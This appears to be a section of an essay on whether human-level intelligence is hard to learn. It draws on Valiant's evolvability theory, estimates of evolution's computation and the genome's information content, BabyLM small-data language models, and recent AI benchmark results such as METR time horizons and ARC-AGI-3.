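In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) asked which biological mechanisms natural selection can produce with realistic populations in realistic time. A random search through genomes would take exponential time, so he looked for cases where small improvements reliably lead to the goal.

In his model, an organism meets conditions described by n yes-or-no variables, such as whether each of n proteins is present in a cell. Every condition x has a best response f(x), either +1 or −1, such as producing another protein or not. The genome encodes a rule r, and its performance is

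$$\mathrm{Perf}_f(r)=\sum_x f(x)\,r(x)\,D(x),$$

where D(x) is how often condition x arises. A perfect rule scores 1 and blind guessing scores 0.

In each generation, mutation creates a limited number of variants, each of which meets a limited number of conditions. Selection picks a variant that performs better by at least some tolerance or, if there is none, one that performs about equally well. A class of functions is evolvable if this process almost always reaches a performance near 1 from any starting genome, with polynomially many generations, variants and experiences. Selection depends only on the total score, not on which conditions the organism handled well.

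Suppose the best response is "yes" exactly when proteins 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and every combination of proteins is equally common. An organism that always responds "yes" scores −0.75. Requiring protein 1 raises the score to 0.25, requiring proteins 1 and 2 raises it to 0.75, and requiring all three raises it to 1. A mutation that adds the irrelevant protein 4 to the rule can also help at first, because "no" is usually the right response. Once the rule includes all three relevant proteins, dropping protein 4 improves the score.

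Valiant proves that all rules of this kind are evolvable when conditions are equally common. For 100 proteins and an error parameter of 0.1, his upper bounds are about 700 generations but 10¹⁸ experiences for each variant, ignoring constants.

Parity functions are not evolvable, no matter how the genome encodes them. Every wrong parity scores exactly 0, the same as guessing, so selection cannot favour one over another until the right combination appears. Valiant concedes that parities look biologically unnatural and says his theory predicts this.

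### Evolution as a restricted learner

A computer can simulate Valiant's evolutionary process by testing variants on examples, so every evolvable class is learnable in polynomial time. Because the process depends only on average performance, a statistical query learner can simulate it too.

Feldman's *Robustness of Evolvability* builds on his earlier result, which completed the proof that a class is evolvable exactly when a polynomial-time learner can learn it from correlational queries. In such a query, the learner asks how strongly a chosen function g correlates with the target f. Roughly, evolution simulates a query through a variant that mixes a little of g into its behaviour. If g correlates with f, that variant performs better and takes over, so the genome records the answer.

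Feldman shows that the result hardly depends on the details of the model. Fixing the tolerance or changing the selection rule doesn't change which classes are evolvable. If fitness depends on the square of the error, or on any other non-linear measure, evolution is as powerful as a learner with unrestricted statistical queries. With Valiant's measure, the two are equally powerful when the frequencies of the conditions are known in advance, but evolution is weaker if one mechanism has to work for all frequencies.

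If human cognition evolved in this way, a fast learner that received the same feedback could have learned each step, so no gap blocked it. But the equivalence covers only one phase of evolution with one fixed target. In Valiant's account, complex organisms evolve over many phases, and the products of one phase become the variables of the next. This process, which he calls evolvable target pursuit, can produce circuits of any complexity as long as each layer is useful by itself.

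A six-bit parity among 100 bits could evolve in this way if the environment first rewarded the parity of one hidden pair, then of a second and a third, and finally their combination. The search would then cover about 14,000 candidates instead of 1.2 billion, much as intermediate labels shorten the search in ordinary learning. Valiant attributes such steps to a lucky combination of environment and earlier evolution. A learner without the same sequence of environments might face the full search.

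Valiant's model of evolution also describes only what evolves reliably, and human cognition may not have evolved reliably. Valiant conjectures that even if real evolution can do more than the model allows, a fast learner could still match it, but no theorem rules out that human cognition arose through a single improbable step.

### The cost of the search

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how much computing power it would take to replay the evolution of nervous systems. They start with 10¹⁹ living insects and, to be generous, give each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly. Adding a factor of ten for other animals gives 10²⁵ neurons. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million, and other models take anywhere from a few operations to billions. Simulating a billion years in one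 year would then take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (Multiplying out their figures puts the lower end nearer 10³⁴.)

Over the whole year, that is at least 10³⁸ operations, a hundred billion times the 10²⁷ that the developer in the previous section could run. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could use far less computation, because natural selection acts mostly on traits other than intelligence, such as immunity, repeats mutations that are reliably lethal, and can get stuck where a person would notice a way around. They say the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and see no basis for a firmer figure. Their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and an environment, which could be small for abstract tests but enormous for a realistic world.

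The same figures limit how much evolution could have found by chance. With 10¹⁹ insects alive at a time and one generation a year for a billion years, about 10²⁸ creatures with nervous systems would have lived. If each had tested a different candidate, evolution could have found a component of about 93 bits by chance, compared with about 60 bits for the developer. A component of 90 bits that gave no benefit until it was complete could therefore have been within evolution's reach, even though finding it would take a billion times more guesses than the developer could make. The fact that evolution used a finite amount of computation doesn't rule out such a component.

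### Whether Earth was lucky

Evolution may also have produced human intelligence only because life evolved on many planets. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two cases. In one, a smooth path of improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life follow it. In the other, only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, any beings who ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet. An event with a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is as unlikely as guessing about 3,300 random bits correctly. If the universe is large enough, our existence is therefore compatible with human intelligence depending on a component that no search on Earth could be expected to find.

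Our existence may still be evidence that intelligence evolves easily, depending on an unsettled question about how observers should reason. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone creates 10 people or 1,000, each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. You are certain to be in the first ten rooms if there are 10 people and have a 1% chance if there are 1,000, so the smaller group is 100 times as likely. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes the larger group 100 times as likely before you learn your room number, and learning it makes the two groups equally likely.

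Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily, because every evolved observer would find that intelligence had evolved whether it was easy or hard. The self-indication assumption favours the view that it evolves easily by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from almost no observation of the world.

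Under self-sampling, the useful evidence comes from animals outside our line of descent, because we would exist whether or not they had become intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have each evolved complex learning, memory and tool use separately from us. If these abilities were extremely hard to evolve from such an ancestor, we wouldn't expect to find them several times on one planet.

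Evolution could still have needed a great deal of luck at two stages. The first is the origin of the nervous system, which may have been very hard to evolve and which all these animals inherited from a common ancestor. The second is the step to human-level ability, which no other species has reached. Shulman and Bostrom point out, however, that humans have caused mass extinctions and occupy the niche that another such species would need. They conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many specific ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but not all of them.

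Luck in the origin of nervous systems matters less to engineers than luck in the step from apes to humans would, because researchers can study and imitate neurons.

### Words a child hears and what the genome adds

Children show that a human brain can acquire human cognition from a modest amount of language. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on realistic amounts of text, use 100 million words as the upper limit of what a child typically hears while learning a language. Spread over ten years, that is about 27,000 words a day, or three hours of speech. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) puts the training data of current language models at trillions of words. At the child's rate, hearing one trillion words would take 100,000 years.

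Children also see, touch and act, and the people around them respond, but this doesn't obviously explain how they master grammar. Linguists have long used the mismatch between what children hear and what they come to know, called the poverty of the stimulus, to argue that much of language is innate. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) applies the argument to language models by noting that young adults pass law school admission tests without having read trillions of sentences.

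Whatever is innate has to fit into the genome and the cell that reads it. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. The brain has on the order of 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, so the genome has less than one bit for every 16,000 of them. That is too little to encode each connection's strength, so the genome can only specify general rules for growth and learning, along with some particular structures.

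As a hint, though, the genome's 6.2 billion bits are far more than the developer could guess, and so is the part that distinguishes us from apes. Human and chimpanzee genomes differ in about 35 million single letters, which take roughly 330 million bits to list. Most of these differences probably don't affect the brain, but a crucial component of a few hundred bits would easily fit within them.

Children's success therefore shows that learning is computationally feasible once the hint is in place, but not that a learner without a genome could do the same. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes 1,000 operations per second to simulate, twenty years of brain activity comes to about 5 × 10²² operations. The electrically realistic model raises this to about 7 × 10²⁵, still less than the developer's 10²⁷. If there is a gap, it must lie in finding a substitute for the genome.

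Valiant regards an organism's skills as the sum of what its ancestors learned over billions of years and what it has learned since conception. He concludes that the training data for a human-level machine may have to cover both.

### Learning a language from a few sentences

A learner may also need less built-in knowledge than the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument suggests. Yang and Piantadosi's *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) describes a learner that has no built-in grammar and can consider any program that generates sentences. The learner prefers short programs that make the observed sentences likely, and it searches by making random changes to its current program.

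Suppose the sentences are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. One program produces equal numbers of a's and b's, and another picks the two numbers independently. If each extra letter pair halves a sentence's probability under the first program, and each extra letter halves it under the second, then n a's followed by n b's are 2ⁿ times as likely under the first program. After ten sentences with an average n of 2, the data are 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely under the first program. Even if that program is 15 bits longer, which lowers its prior probability by a factor of about 33,000, it is still about 32 times as probable as the second.

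The 2022 version of the work tested 74 artificial languages, including some with patterns too complex for an ordinary phrase-structure grammar to produce. The learner almost always found the right program from small amounts of data. This is much stronger than the earlier result for an ideal learner, because an ordinary computer carried out the search. But the programs were short, and a grammar of English would need a much longer one. If the search had to test a fixed share of all programs of a given length, each additional bit would double the work. The experiments are evidence that a learner without innate grammar can succeed with little data, but they don't show how fast the computation grows as programs get longer.

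Doing part of the search beforehand can reduce the computation needed during learning. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) first trains a network on many small artificial languages, which biases it toward the kinds of patterns they share. The network then learns new languages of this kind from a few examples. The preliminary training plays the role that evolution plays for a child.

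### Models on a child's allowance of words

Steven Piantadosi has also argued that large language models undermine the case for innate grammar, because they succeed with few built-in assumptions and because methods for training them on small amounts of text will inevitably improve. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive* replies that unconstrained learning from enormous amounts of data is not how humans learn. Resolving the disagreement then depends on whether those methods do improve, which BabyLM measures.

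*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. The challenge's main track allows 100 million words of training text, and a smaller one allows 10 million. The standard 100-million-word text is only partly like what children hear. About 29 million words are speech addressed to children, and the rest includes 26 million words from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. Models could go through the text about ten times.

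Results varied greatly with the ability tested. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, some models did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. On GLUE, a set of tasks about sentence meaning, they fell short of both Llama and people. On a test of everyday knowledge, scores stayed below 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words are far behind children at understanding what speakers imply.

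Grammar therefore seems learnable from about as many words as a child encounters, at least to the standard that BLiMP tests. Meaning and world knowledge seem to need more than this amount of text. The cause could be a computational gap or a lack of information in the text, since a child learns about the physical world mainly by living in it.

The organisers also measured how closely models resemble people, for example whether the same words are hard for both to read and whether both learn words in a similar order. A model trained on 10 million words had the highest average, 31.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The best model trained on 100 million words scored 26.5. These low scores fit the prediction of van Rooij and colleagues that AI systems will differ from people under rigorous testing, but they measure how well models imitate people, not whether models match people's abilities.

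Curriculum learning was the most popular approach, but new network designs and training objectives helped more. Corrections from a larger teacher model did not produce better results overall than ordinary text. No new entry in the main track had a higher average score on the language tasks than the best baseline, a design that had won the year before. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round that adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

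### What large models can do

Developers train the largest models on as much data as they can get, rather than limiting them to the number of words a child encounters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks mostly involve software and have clear criteria for success, so they cover only part of what people do.

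ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning on the spot. It consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. In September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for running models, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

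Open-ended work remains harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

### What the models owe to text

Ordinary training, using a large but feasible amount of computation, has produced models with abilities that many people expected to be out of reach. The abilities on which these models match people are therefore not behind a statistical–computational gap for learners with a similar amount and kind of data.

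The training text was unusually helpful, however. At roughly ten bits per word, a trillion words hold about 10¹³ bits, more than a thousand times the capacity of the genome. The text also records much of human reasoning step by step, in textbooks, worked solutions, arguments and computer code. Joshi and colleagues proved that a rule can be easy to learn from recorded steps even when it is infeasible to learn without them. A model's success with such text therefore doesn't show that it could have learned the same ability from behaviour alone.

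Language models learn from text describing methods that people took thousands of years to find, using brains that evolution had already produced. The models therefore start from the results of both evolution and human discovery, as a child starts from the genome. This doesn't weaken the evidence that human abilities can feasibly be learned from the human record, which developers already have. But the models provide little evidence about how hard it would be to find these abilities without people to learn from.

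Recorded steps also can't account for everything, because the environments in ARC-AGI-3 were new and a model had to work out their rules by acting in them. Training can also go beyond recorded steps where software can check a model's own attempts, as in the method of Rajaraman and colleagues. The best candidate for an ability that such training cannot reach would be one with neither recorded steps nor partial results that can be checked.

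### What a success or a failure settles

When a trained model succeeds, its success rules out a gap only for that ability and that kind of data. Learning fluent grammar from 100 million words shows that there is no gap for grammar at that amount of data, but it doesn't show the same for understanding implied meaning. When a model needs trillions of words to become competent, it remains open whether an efficient algorithm could reach the same competence with as many words as a child receives. Everything that trained models have achieved is therefore compatible with a more modest gap, between the amount of data that suffices in principle and the amount that known methods need.

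A model could also match people on many tests and still lack an all-or-nothing component of the kind described in the previous section. But each new ability models gain leaves fewer abilities that could depend on such a component. If no test of useful work could ever detect the component, competence would not require it.

A model's failure is weaker evidence than a success, because it may come from the data, the network design, the amount of computation or the test itself. On a test that asks models for the past tense of invented words, BabyLM models showed no progress during the first 10 to 50 million words of training and then began to improve. A researcher who had stopped training at 10 million words might have concluded that the ability was out of reach. Scores of 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 would have supported a similar conclusion, which was shown to be wrong within six months.

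The decades of failure on planted clique are stronger evidence than models' failure to learn some human abilities, because the planted clique problem stayed fixed and its data certainly contained the answer. For the human abilities that models still lack, researchers often can't tell whether the available data contain enough information to learn them.
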